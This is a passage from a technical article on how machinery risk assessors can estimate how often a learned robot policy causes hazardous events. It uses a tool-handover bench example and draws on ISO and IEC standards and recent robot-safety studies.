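# Estimating how often a learned robot policy will do something hazardous

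## Why a learned policy has no published failure rate

Machinery risk assessment is the procedure by which the builder of a machine works out how it could injure people, how badly and how often, and then decides what to change. European law requires it of anyone who makes or rebuilds a machine for sale. Lundteigen (2026) notes in *Machine safety*, a Norwegian university course text, that the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the present directive on 20 January 2027, brings rules on autonomous machines and artificial intelligence. Engineers estimate how often injuries could happen partly from failure data, where such data exist. Makers of switches, relays and valves publish figures from which an engineer can compute a failure rate per hour. Nobody publishes such a figure for a learned policy, a control program trained on data, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings and instructions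 into robot motion. A builder who uses one next to a worker must still estimate the likelihood of injury.

Suppose a robot arm at an assembly bench uses a learned policy to pick tools from a tray and hand them to an assembler 20 times an hour. A certified force limit in the control system stops the arm when it presses too hard against something. Two things can go wrong. In event A, the arm makes contact with the assembler hard enough to trip the limit. In event B, the arm hands over a sharp tool point first, or drops it. The forces on the arm stay normal during event B, so the limit cannot detect it. The example and its numbers are invented, but the layout is a recognised one. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers the use of conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI system controls.

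### What needs a probability

The vocabulary comes from ISO 12100, the general international standard on machinery risk. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2010), defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. At the bench, the moving arm and the knife blade are hazards that are present all day. Events A and B are hazardous events, but they don't always cause harm such as a bruise or a cut, since a dropped knife may land on an empty mat.

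ISO splits the probability of harm into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the technical and human possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft of the next edition, keeps these three elements; DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft under public enquiry until 14 September 2026. Exposure is high because the assembler works within reach of the arm for most of the shift. Avoidance depends on the person and on speed, since a skilled assembler can pull a hand away from a slow arm much more easily than from a falling blade. The policy mainly affects the probability that the hazardous event occurs, which is the element the builder has the least information about.

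To estimate how likely a hazardous event is, ISO suggests four kinds of evidence: reliability and other statistical data, accident history, history of damage to health, and comparison with similar machines. A new policy has little of any of these. Even a clean record helps little, because ISO warns that the absence of accidents is no reason to presume a low risk. ISO accepts that many assessments can only be qualitative, and it prefers that effort go into reducing risk rather than into exact estimates. Most risk tools therefore use classes on a short scale instead of a number. But a builder still needs a reason to choose one class over the next, and for a relay that reason is a measured failure rate.

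### Where hardware rates come from

A manufacturer can cycle a batch of nominally identical switches on a test bench until some of them fail. The figure that comes out is B10D, the number of cycles by which 10% of the batch has failed in a dangerous way. To turn it into a time, the engineer estimates how often the switch will operate each year (n) and computes the mean time to dangerous failure:

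MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × n)

The dangerous failure rate is one divided by the mean time to dangerous failure. Lundteigen calculates it for a contactor, the heavy-duty relay that cuts power to a circular saw when someone opens its door. With a B10D of 2 million cycles and one opening a day, the mean time to dangerous failure is about 54,800 years, or roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. This figure is calculated rather than observed, and it assumes a constant failure rate. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* explains that this assumption suits a component in its useful life, but not one that is still burning in or already wearing out.

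Lundteigen then supposes that the door opens once a minute for 16 hours a day. The mean time drops to 57 years and the rate climbs to about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly a thousandfold increase for the same part. So a hardware failure rate also depends on how people use the part. It is still publishable because one number that the buyer knows, cycles per year, accounts for nearly all of the difference.

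An engineer calculates a safety function's PFH, its average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, from the failure rates of its parts. A safety function is one whose failure immediately increases risk, such as the force limit. PFH used to stand for a "probability" per hour. The 2023 revision of ISO 13849-1 changed the wording, without any technical consequence according to DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance body. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, while IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and its machinery offshoot IEC 62061 use safety integrity level (SIL).

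| Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | PL | SIL | Average hours per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | a | none | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 100,000 to 330,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 330,000 to 1 million |
| 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 1 million to 10 million |
| 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 10 million to 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 (not used for machinery) | 100 million to 1 billion |

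Performance levels (PLs) rate safety functions, so the learned policy, which the safety functions guard against, does not have one. If the force limit at the bench has PL d, its builder claims less than one dangerous failure of the limit per million hours. That claim does not cover how often the policy will drive the arm into the assembler, or hazards involving knives.

### Why the policy's errors are systematic

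IEC 61508 classifies every failure of a safety-related system as either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018), a mailing-list post, reproduces the definitions. Random hardware failures come from degradation. Parts wear at different speeds and manufacturing tolerances scatter their lifetimes, so equipment with many parts fails at a predictable rate but at unpredictable times. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove it. Ordinary maintenance usually leaves the cause in place, and an engineer can reproduce the failure by simulating the cause.

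A learned policy is software, and software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition's vocabulary, adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology. A policy differs from older control software in the size and strangeness of its input. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe one common type, the vision-language-action policy, which connects visual and linguistic knowledge to robot actions. Its input is the camera images plus the user's request. They note that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the environment or the robot's body changes, and that recognising a new cup does not determine how to grip it.

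Suppose the handover policy works correctly except when a bright reflection falls on the tray, which makes it mistake the blade for the handle and present the tool point first. It will do this every time that reflection appears, and a restart won't fix it. Some policies draw random numbers when they generate a motion, so the same image might lead to a good handover three times and a bad one the fourth. Even then, the chance of error for that image is a property of the trained network, not a result of parts wearing out.

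Testing more robots that run the same policy reveals less about its failure rate than testing more switches reveals about theirs. Switches differ slightly from one another, so a thousand of them provide a thousand different lifetimes. A thousand robots with the same policy share the same flaw, and they will tend to fail together when they meet a situation that triggers it, such as a particular reflection. Fleet hours are informative to the extent that the robots meet different situations.

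According to the IEC text in Ladkin's extract, failure rates from random hardware failures can also be quantified with reasonable accuracy, but those from systematic failures cannot, because nobody can easily predict the events that lead to them. Lundteigen (2026) recalls in *Functional safety* that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many specialists objected that a software fault could stay hidden for years until a specific operating condition triggered it. In response, the standards set requirements on process (specification, modular design, testing, control of changes) and left systematic faults largely out of the calculated figure.

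### A fixed flaw and a random supply of inputs

Software that fails on a given input will always fail on it, but the process that presents inputs may well be random, and then the failures are random in time too. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics of software reliability, uses this argument to reject the conclusion some readers draw from IEC 61508, that statistics has no place in the analysis of software.

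Applied to the bench, the argument gives a definition. Sort the situations that the arm meets into conditions 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let w be the share of handovers that take place under each condition and e the policy's chance of error there, which is 0 or 1 for a policy without random numbers. The error probability per handover is

p = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

and at 20 handovers an hour the hourly rate is 20p. The e's belong to the policy. The w's belong to the site. Say that light glancing off passing trolleys puts a reflection on the tray in one handover out of 2,000. Event B then happens 0.01 times an hour, or once in 100 hours. Move the same arm, with the same trained network, to a bench beside a busy aisle where one handover in 100 meets a reflection, and the rate becomes 0.2 an hour, once in five hours. Neither figure is "the" failure rate of the policy. A supplier who printed one on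 a data sheet would have to print the operating conditions with it, meaning the mix of objects, layouts, lighting, people and instructions with their frequencies, and the buyer would have to check that the mix matched. For the contactor, the equivalent check was a count of door openings.

IEC's pessimism about numbers and the chapter's optimism therefore conflict less than they seem to. Engineers can't derive a policy's error rate from the properties of its parts, the way they derive a PFH, but they can measure it for one particular source of inputs.

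Two standard models turn such measurements into rates. In a Bernoulli process, each handover has the same error probability p, independent of the others, so the chance of N handovers without an error is (1 − p)ᴺ. In a Poisson process, errors occur in continuous time at a constant average rate λ, regardless of past errors, so the chance of t hours without an error is e^(−λt). When errors are rare, the two models agree, with λ = 20p in the example. At λ = 0.01 per hour, the chance of 100 hours without event B is about 37%. The Bernoulli model suits event B, which can only happen during a handover. The Poisson model is more convenient for event A if the arm can also strike someone between handovers.

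*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* observes that the Poisson rate λ is exactly what IEC means by the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). A policy's measured failure rate therefore has the same unit as a safety function's PFH, and an engineer can compare the two. The chapter says the Bernoulli failure probability p does not match PFD, the average probability that a safety function fails when a situation requires it to act. It interprets PFD as the fraction of time the function is unavailable, and software that runs but gives a wrong answer is still available. This reading is narrow, because IEC's own note to the definition, which the chapter reproduces, also counts failures caused by the demand itself, and the probability of those failures looks much like p. It is safer to use p for the policy and PFD for the safety function.

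### When the model fails

Both models assume that the chance of an error stays constant and that errors are independent of one another. Both assumptions can be false for robots at work.

Clustering is the most serious problem for these estimates. Suppose the errors come not from trolleys but from winter sun that reaches the tray for one hour in a working year of 2,000 hours. The average is still 0.01 errors per hour, but all 20 of the year's errors fall in that hour, unless the assembler stops the arm after the first. The chance that a random 100 hours of operation contains no error is about 95%, compared with 37% under the Poisson model. An engineer who saw 100 clean hours and assumed independence would be far too confident that the error rate was low. Handovers in the same light from the same tray are closer to one observation than to 20, so a set of such trials supports less confidence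 than the same number of independent trials.

Successive camera frames within a single handover are not independent trials. Gao and colleagues stress that a robot's actions change the environment and therefore its next observation, so a bad grasp two seconds in affects what the policy sees a second later. The sensible unit for estimating a failure rate is the rollout, one complete attempt at the task.

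Earlier rollouts can also affect later ones. The Bernoulli argument in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* assumes that demands are far enough apart for the software to restart from the same state each time. A policy that remembers earlier attempts does not restart this way, and Gao and colleagues describe memory that stores records or skills for later use without changing the network's parameters. The policy's hundredth handover may go differently from its first even if the tray is the same. Changes at the site, such as a new tool supplier or a rearranged bench, also change the w's and therefore λ.

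Updates also make a failure rate hard to estimate. When dangerous software fails, its makers normally change it, and the chapter counts the changed software as a new item, since a change of design is not a repair. Hours run on the old version therefore don't count towards the new version's failure rate. Retraining a policy to cope with reflections may leave the other e's as they were, or it may shift some of them in ways that nobody has yet looked for. A policy that keeps learning on the job is harder still, because it keeps changing and so has no constant rate. ISO's draft now lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence among the causes of malfunction, alongside software errors.

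## Choosing the occurrence class in a machinery risk assessment

Machinery risk tools require a builder to pick an occurrence class, such as "rarely" or "likely", even when the builder has no failure rate for the policy. The class helps determine how reliable the safety functions around the robot must be, so a wrong choice can leave people under-protected or make the builder pay for unnecessary protection.

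### Which standard governs the choice

Industrial robots have their own safety standard, ISO 10218, and its first part is for robot makers. The 2011 edition of that part had six paragraphs on risk assessment, including a list of situations to consider, such as teaching, maintenance and unexpected start-up. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared it with the 2025 edition in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that those paragraphs have been replaced by a single requirement that the maker assess the robot's risks in accordance with ISO 12100:2010. Under ISO's drafting rules, a dated reference means only the cited edition, so robot makers will keep working from the 2010 text after a new ISO 12100 appears, until ISO amends the robot standard.

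The new edition of ISO 12100 is late. The first draft failed at CEN, the European standards body, and the second failed at both ISO and CEN, according to IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026). ISO opened voting on a third draft on 20 July 2026, according to Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), and closed it on 15 September. The 2010 edition remains current until a draft passes. Certifico adds that the 2010 edition is not harmonised under the new Machinery Regulation and does not cover all its requirements, so a builder can't rely on it alone to show compliance from January 2027.

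A successful third draft of the revised EN ISO 12100 would probably not help an assessor choose the occurrence class. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software, goes through the main changes clause by clause. Under risk estimation, it lists new text on measuring emissions such as noise and the deletion of a note about bypassed protective measures, but no change to the occurrence of a hazardous event. The French labour ministry's objections to the second draft concerned guards for moving transmission parts and the definition of tolerable risk. The new text does mention artificial intelligence under the limits of use and the possible states of the machine, but an assessor works through both before estimating any likelihood.

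### What the assessor is supposed to look at

Each of the four kinds of evidence that ISO 12100 suggests for judging occurrence falls short at the bench for a different reason. The arm's maker can supply reliability data such as failure rates for brakes and drives, but these cover only wrong movements caused by a broken component. Event A, the hard contact with the assembler, can happen with every component in working order. The assessor needs the number of hard contacts per hour at this bench, which only someone who has run or simulated the policy there can supply.

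Accident history takes years to accumulate, and the record has to start again each time the policy is retrained. History of damage to health is useful for hazards like noise and vibration, where injury builds up over months, but not for sudden injuries, such as a stab wound when the robot hands someone a knife point first.

An assessor can't carry over the occurrence of a collision from the same arm running a conventional program, because that program repeats a fixed path while the learned policy works out a new one at each handover. The severity of the collision and much of the chance of avoiding it do carry over, since the arm's mass, reach and top speed are the same.

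Assessors can also draw on earlier assessments. *A Deep Learning Method to Mitigate the Impact of Subjective Factors* (2024) trains a neural network on written descriptions of hazardous events at an industrial robot, each paired with the risk index, from 1 to 6, that people had given it. Median validation accuracy rose from about 56% to 97% after the small data set was enlarged with artificial variants. On new events, about 80% of the network's errors were of two points or fewer. The paper calls these errors small, although two points is a third of the scale. A tool like this makes assessments more consistent, but it learns the ratings assessors tend to give. If they formed their judgements on robots with fixed programs, it will apply those judgements to the learned policy as well.

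### Machine learning inside specified limits

ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report on machine learning in machinery, contains a worked comparison of this kind, which starts from what the learning can change. In one example, a laser cutter learns how to free cut parts from a metal sheet, using 180 pins and more than 2,500 suction cups, and passes on what it has learned to other machines. The learning adds no risk because guards keep people away from the cutting table whatever the machine does.

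A driverless truck without learning follows fixed routes, mostly separated from people, while one with learning chooses its own route and speed through areas where people turn up at random. The report's table lists the same hazard for both trucks, a collision with bystanders or obstacles, and gives reasons why the learning truck's risk can be higher: it may move faster, accelerate harder, change direction suddenly, or travel where there isn't enough clearance. The comparison gives no figure for the increase and no method for estimating one. The remedies are physical: sensors that slow or stop the truck, a detection field that adjusts to its speed, and a speed low enough that contact does no harm.

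ISO concludes that ISO 12100 can fully address the risks of AI in machinery, as long as the manufacturer has specified the intended use and its limits. The report accordingly excludes machine learning "designed to act beyond specified limits that can result in unpredictable effects". It also excludes AI inside safety systems, such as a learned person detector that triggers the stop.

A general-purpose policy, which takes requests in everyday language and handles whatever objects it finds, is hard to place on either side of that line. A supplier could argue that nobody designs such a policy to exceed its limits, and that its reach, speed and force are limited like those of any other arm. That argument works fairly well for event A. The learning truck is in the same position, since its movements vary inside a fixed boundary and ISO accepts that its encounters with people there are undetermined.

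It works badly for event B, in which the arm hands over the knife point first or drops it. The relevant limit there is on which objects the arm picks up and how it holds them. If the request is "clear the bench" and the bench may hold anything, the manufacturer has not specified that limit, and a sceptic would say that the policy has no limit to stay within. The report's wording supports either reading.

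The exclusion removes guidance but not the legal duty to assess the risk. The revision of ISO 12100 won't provide that guidance either, because it absorbs two other reports from the same series as annexes but not this one.

A builder can avoid the question by limiting the policy to a fixed set of requests and a list of approved tools, with a check in ordinary software that refuses everything else. This brings the bench much closer to the case ISO had in mind. It also produces a written description of the operating conditions, and anyone who later measures the policy's error rate will need that description to know what to test.

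### How the tools take the value

ISO 12100 does not prescribe a scale. The methods are in a companion guide, ISO/TR 14121-2. In the current revision of ISO 12100, the second draft listed this guide as a binding reference, but the third mentions it only in a note. The tools in common use are matrices, graphs, numerical scores and hybrids of these. A plain risk matrix combines severity with one overall probability of harm, so the assessor has to judge occurrence, exposure and avoidance together.

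A risk graph treats each element of risk separately. In the version that Lundteigen reproduces, the assessor follows branches for severity (two levels), exposure (two), occurrence (three) and avoidance (two) to reach a risk index from 1 to 6. A learned policy must therefore be assigned to one of three occurrence classes. Lundteigen also shows a hybrid method that adds scores for exposure, occurrence and avoidance, then combines the sum with severity in a matrix. IEC 62061 uses this method to set the SIL required of a safety function.

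| Score | Severity (Se) | Exposure (Fr), for stays of 10 minutes or more | Occurrence (Pr) | Avoiding harm (Av) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | | at least once a day | very high | impossible |
| 4 | death, loss of an eye or arm | at least every two weeks | likely | |
| 3 | broken limb, loss of a finger | at least once a year | possible | rarely |
| 2 | needs a doctor | less than once a year | rarely | |
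| 1 | needs first aid | | negligible | probable |

The exposure column gives frequencies, but the occurrence column gives only words, which people interpret differently. *A Deep Learning Method to Mitigate the Impact of Subjective Factors* cites an experiment in which subjects assigned numbers to verbal probability labels, and the numbers varied even when the labels came with detailed explanations. It also notes that assessors can seldom check their estimates afterwards because the events are rare.

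So even a builder who has measured the policy's error rate has no official way to turn it into an occurrence score. Borrowing the exposure bands would be a mistake. In the earlier example, event B happened 0.01 times an hour, or about once in two and a half weeks of single-shift work. That falls into the exposure band between two weeks and a year, which corresponds by position to "rarely" on the occurrence scale. Offering a knife point first twenty times a year would then count as rare. A builder who intends to measure should write down class boundaries in events per hour before the results come in.

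The boundaries between occurrence classes can be coarse. The exposure scale has boundaries at an hour, a day, two weeks and a year, each 14 to 26 times longer than the one before, and each SIL covers a factor of ten in dangerous failures per hour. If the occurrence classes are about as wide, an estimate within a factor of ten of the true rate will usually fall in the correct class or an adjacent one.

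The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 has branches only for severity, exposure and avoidance, and leads directly to a required PL. Annex A allows a requirement one level lower when the probability of the hazardous event is low. An assessor who knows nothing about occurrence therefore keeps the original level, which is the cautious default. IEC 62061 has no such default, because the assessor has to pick one of five occurrence scores every time and must deliberately choose a cautious one.

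### The bench scored twice

To decide how good the force limit has to be for event A, the assessor scores the situation without it, because they are specifying that limit. An arm that pins a hand against the edge of the bench could break or crush a finger, so severity is 3. The assembler works within reach of the arm for most of the shift, so exposure is 5. The arm is slow and the assembler is watching it, so avoiding harm is probable and scores 1.

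The SIL required for the same bench can change with the assessor's opinion of the policy. A pessimistic assessor gives occurrence a 5, which makes the sum 11, and for severity 3 the matrix requires SIL 2. An optimistic assessor who points to smooth demonstrations and gives it a 2 gets a sum of 8 and SIL 1. If the optimistic assessor chooses 1, "negligible", the sum is 7 and the matrix requires only "other measures", so the force limit needn't meet IEC 62061 at all.

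The result also depends on how easily the assembler can get away, as the next table shows for severity 3 and exposure 5.

| Avoiding harm | Pr 1 | Pr 2 | Pr 3 | Pr 4 | Pr 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable (1) | other measures | SIL 1 | SIL 1 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| Rarely (3) | SIL 1 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | SIL 2 |
| Impossible (5) | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |

In the top row, the requirement drops when the builder can justify moving from 5 to 4, then stays the same until 1, so evidence that moves the policy from "likely" to "rarely" does not change it. With a faster arm, or a hand that has no room to withdraw, the requirement drops between 4 and 3 instead. It is useful to find these steps before planning any trials. Conventional machines have them too. Lundteigen scores a circular saw at severity 4, exposure 4, occurrence 3 and avoidance 3. The last three add up to 10,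 which at severity 4 requires SIL 2. If the occurrence were "likely" instead of "possible", the saw's door switch and contactor would need SIL 3.

ISO 13849-1 gives a similar spread for event A. Serious injury, frequent exposure and a fair chance of avoidance lead to PL d. The rule for low occurrence would lower this to PL c, which corresponds to the drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The standard has no rule that would then remove the requirement.

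The choice of occurrence class may matter less for a robot arm, because Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1:2025 sets the required safety level in advance. Safety functions need PL d or SIL 2, except on robots with a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s, which need only PL b or SIL 1. Robot standards take precedence over general ones. If the bench arm exceeds any of those limits, its maker has to supply PL d or SIL 2 functions even if the occurrence score is low. A high score causes a problem only in the bottom row of the table, which requires SIL 3 when the built-in functions may provide only SIL 2.

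In event B, the falling knife is almost impossible to avoid, so with severity 3 and exposure 5 the table requires SIL 2 or SIL 3, depending on occurrence. But the force limit cannot detect the event, and the bench has no other function to which that requirement could apply. The score still shows that the risk needs reducing some other way, and ISO 12100 puts design changes before safety devices.

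Suppose the arm sets each tool down in a cradle and withdraws before the assembler reaches in, and every blade wears a sheath. Severity and avoidance both fall to 1. With occurrence still at 5, the sum is 11 and the matrix requires only other measures. Even if the policy is as clumsy as before, the assessor no longer needs to know how clumsy it is.

### Assuming the worst until data exist

The simplest practice is to give every learned policy the highest occurrence class until somebody has data. This requires no trials, and the class stays valid if the builder retrains the network, brings in new tools or moves the bench next to a window, because it never depended on the policy's behaviour.

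If a high occurrence class leads to a requirement that the arm's built-in functions don't meet, the builder has to slow the arm down, add protective equipment or fence it off. Measurements of how much this reduces productivity for learned policies are hard to find, but a related default gives some idea. Many robot cells have a scanner that stops the robot when someone enters a protective field, and builders usually size that field for the worst case without looking at where people go. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, filmed two working cells over several shifts, tracked where people walked, and replayed the tracks against alternative field sizes to count the stops each would have caused. A larger field lets the robot move faster but causes more stops as people pass by. In one cell the best compromise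 cut the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

The sample is small and comes from companies that agreed to take part, and confidentiality agreements prevented publication of most of the data. Bajrami and colleagues also relaxed a worst-case assumption about where people are, not about how the robot errs. Still, 9% is a plausible order of magnitude for the loss a cautious default can cause in a running cell.

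Defaults also tend to stay, so a "very high" entered provisionally may remain until the robot is scrapped. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German system integrators in which 66% expected safety-relevant data to help them with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell that was already running. The researchers' own partners were reluctant to change a safety concept that had passed acceptance, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

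Another weakness of the default is that every policy gets a 5. A policy that drops a knife once a month receives the same assessment as one that does so once a decade, and the builder gets no credit for buying the better one. This hardly matters for event A, because the force limit works either way. For event B, if the tools can't be sheathed and the handover can't go through a cradle, the assembler's protection depends mostly on the policy's own error rate, which the default ignores.

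### Estimating with an upper bound

Alternatively, the builder can measure the rate and enter the highest value still compatible with the data instead of the best estimate. The difference is large when the event has not been observed. After 100 hours without event B, the best estimate is a rate of zero, which would justify even the lowest occurrence class. But a policy with a true rate of 0.03 per hour has a 5% chance of running for 100 hours without the event, so the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.03 per hour, or about once every 33 hours.

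To claim less than one event in 100 hours, the builder needs 300 hours without an event, or about seven and a half weeks of single shifts. To claim less than one event in a working year of 2,000 hours, the builder needs 6,000 such hours, or three years. These figures hold only if errors are independent and the policy stays unchanged, so a builder who updates the network every month cannot reach the low occurrence classes by event-free running alone.

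The two practices also differ in what happens when the class is wrong. A worst-case class that is too high reduces the company's output, while a measured class that is too low may get somebody hurt. In the work of Bajrami and colleagues, the camera is used only for recommendations, a safety engineer reviews each one, and the smaller field still has to satisfy the separation formula, with its assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s. A tracking error can therefore lead to a poor recommendation without weakening the protection. A measured occurrence class lacks these safeguards because it helps determine the required integrity of the force limit itself. If the trials missed the conditions in which the policy fails, the builder gets more contacts than expected and a less reliable limit to stop them.

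For event A, the highest class is the better choice in most cases. An industrial arm above the small-robot thresholds comes with PL d or SIL 2 functions anyway, so a low occurrence score would save little and could be badly wrong. Likewise, a builder with no measured rate for the policy has no grounds for using the one-level reduction in ISO 13849-1. Measuring the rate is worthwhile where avoidance is close to impossible and the top class raises the requirement to SIL 3, because lowering the score from 4 to 3 then brings the requirement back to what the arm already has. It is also worthwhile for hazards like event B that no safety function can detect and no design change has removed. There the builder needs the rate to decide whether the robot should hand over knives at all.

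## Defining the hazardous event and counting exposure

Before the first trial, a builder measuring a policy's error rate has to decide which events to count and what to divide the count by. Robotics papers mostly report a task success rate, the share of rollouts that reach the goal. Subtracting that from 100% doesn't give the hazard rate, because the result includes harmless failures, such as freezing above the tray, and leaves out rollouts where the policy swings the blade past the assembler's face before handing it over correctly.

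The share of failures that are dangerous depends on the task. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) tested learned policies on laboratory handling. Policies that failed at lifting mostly ran out of time, often because the arm never began its grasp. When the task was to insert a vial into a rack, only about 16% of one policy's failures were timeouts, and the rest were safety failures.

Two policies with similar success rates can fail in different ways. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) had two policies each try 20 times to put an energy bar on a tray. One succeeded 13 times and the other 14. Six of the first policy's seven failures were missed grasps or early drops, while the second picked up the bar every time and failed only by not putting it on the tray. With a knife instead of an energy bar, the early drops would be event B. In a pancake-flipping task,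 a policy that succeeded in 4 of 23 attempts hit nothing, while one that succeeded in 11 of 17 collided with something twice. The counts are too small to rank the two on collisions, but the success rate doesn't measure collisions. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, count reliability as safety evidence only when a study ties it to a hazard.

### Unsafe successes in simulation

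*SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) scored success and safety separately on 97 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task is built around a hazard, with at least one direct but unsafe way to reach the goal and at least one safe way. In 27 tasks the hazard exists before the arm moves anything, such as when it has to move a coffee can that has a bottle standing on it. Another 40 concern the movement itself, such as carrying a dumbbell past a pair of glasses. The last 30 concern the state the arm leaves behind, so the simulation runs for five more seconds after the arm reaches the goal, in case something rolls away or falls.

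Four policies, none of them trained on these tasks, attempted each one under three wordings of the instruction, with ten rollouts in each of three fixed scenes. That makes 34,920 rollouts, a third of them with the plain instruction. Those came out as follows:

| | No safety violation | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 9.8% | 23.9% |
| Did not reach the goal | 20.5% | 45.8% |

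The policies failed in 66% of rollouts and violated a safety condition in 70%, but the two figures are close only by coincidence. About a third of the violations happened in rollouts that reached the goal, and 31% of the failures involved no violation. The policies violated a safety condition in 71% of the successful rollouts.

A low violation rate can also mean that a policy does very little. GR00T N1.7 had the lowest violation rate on the final-state tasks, 39%, but it reached the goal in only 11% of all rollouts. Luo and colleagues suspect that it rarely got as far as placing the object. Describing the specific hazard in the instruction didn't help much, as success fell to 22% and the violation rate was 72%.

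A builder can't use any of these percentages as an occurrence probability, because every scene contains a hazard by design, the examples concern damage to objects rather than people, and all the rollouts took place in simulation. The study is useful for its scoring method, which a builder can copy at a real bench.

### Collisions with real people

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, counted contacts between a physical robot arm and the people working with it. They trained a vision-language-action policy on demonstrations in which one person assembled something while another steered the robot. Then 16 participants each assembled a radio twice, with ten handovers each time. The policy planned 16 movement steps at once. One version carried out 4 of them before planning again, while the other carried out 12, with a correction that held the arm near its waiting position until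 the participant was ready.

The study counted three kinds of event. A mistake is an error that the policy recovers from by itself, a failure is one after which a person has to reset the robot, and a handover collision is any touch on an outstretched hand. The 12-step version made more mistakes than the 4-step version, but it had fewer failures and finished sooner, and 11 of the 16 participants preferred it. A buyer who compared failures, speed or user preference would have picked the 12-step version, even though it had eight collisions in 160 handovers (5%, or 0.5 per session), against one in 160 (0.6%, or 0.06 per session) for the 4-step version.

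The difference in collisions is barely statistically significant, and Xu and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they ran. Most of the collisions were light touches, nobody got hurt, and no participant mentioned them as a source of discomfort. So 5% is not an estimate of how often event A happens, since event A requires enough force to trip the limit.

### Writing a definition that two people would count alike

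*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Of three members of the research team who watched, two called it a failure and one a success. The paper recommends writing detailed criteria beforehand, having someone else do the scoring, and not telling the scorer which policy is running. The same advice suits hazardous events, because a scorer who wants the robot to pass can easily decide that a touch was too light to matter.

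A countable definition needs a physical threshold, the people or things that the event involves, a rule for where one event ends and the next begins, and a detection method. For the bench, it might look like this:

| | Event A: hard contact | Event B: unsafe handover of a sharp tool |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Contact force reaches the trip setting of the force limit | The point faces the assembler's hand when the gripper opens, or the tool falls before the assembler holds it |
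| Who or what | Arm, gripper or held tool against any part of the assembler | Any sharp tool, whether or not it touches anyone |
| One event | Everything until the assembler restarts the arm | At most one per handover |
| Detection | Trip log, with video to remove trips against the bench or a trolley | Video review of every handover |
| Likely misses | Contacts during a fault of the force limit | Tools that the gripper or a hand hides from the camera |

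Neither definition mentions injury. ISO 12100 treats the chance of avoiding harm as a separate element. If a builder counts only the drops that cut somebody and then also scores avoidance, the estimate includes the assembler's ability to avoid harm twice.

The force threshold for event A is hard to choose. Luo and colleagues count any contact of at least 0.1 N, roughly the weight of a 10 g object, that lasts several frames. That works for checking whether a robot brushed against a glass, but at the bench it would record nearly every normal handover. The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, are much higher. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), most of them are preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature. The survey also gives an impact threshold at the shoulder muscle of about 168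 N for a wedge and 272 N for a cylinder. A single force threshold would therefore wrongly treat a blunt forearm and the edge of a gripper as equally harmful. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports that newer experiments distinguish the onset of pain from the most a person will tolerate, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that acceptable limits depend on the person and the context.

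If event A is tied to the trip setting, lowering the setting raises the count even though the policy is no worse. Recording the peak force of every contact avoids this, because the builder can recount the same trials at another threshold. *ContactRL* (2025) did something similar, logging the maximum and mean force on the palm each time a person handed a small object to a robot arm. Forces differed between participants, so a threshold rarely reached with one person may often be reached with another.

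When violations recur, the event count depends on the rule for separating them. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeManip* that an automatic monitor that stops at the first violation cannot count a second. Their monitor resets once the robot returns to a safe state, so one rollout can contribute several events.

### Choosing the denominator

A rate per rollout mixes up how dangerous a policy is with how much it does. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, separate the two with an identity. They call a rollout engaged once the arm touches a relevant object, and then

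violations per rollout = share of rollouts engaged × violations per engaged rollout

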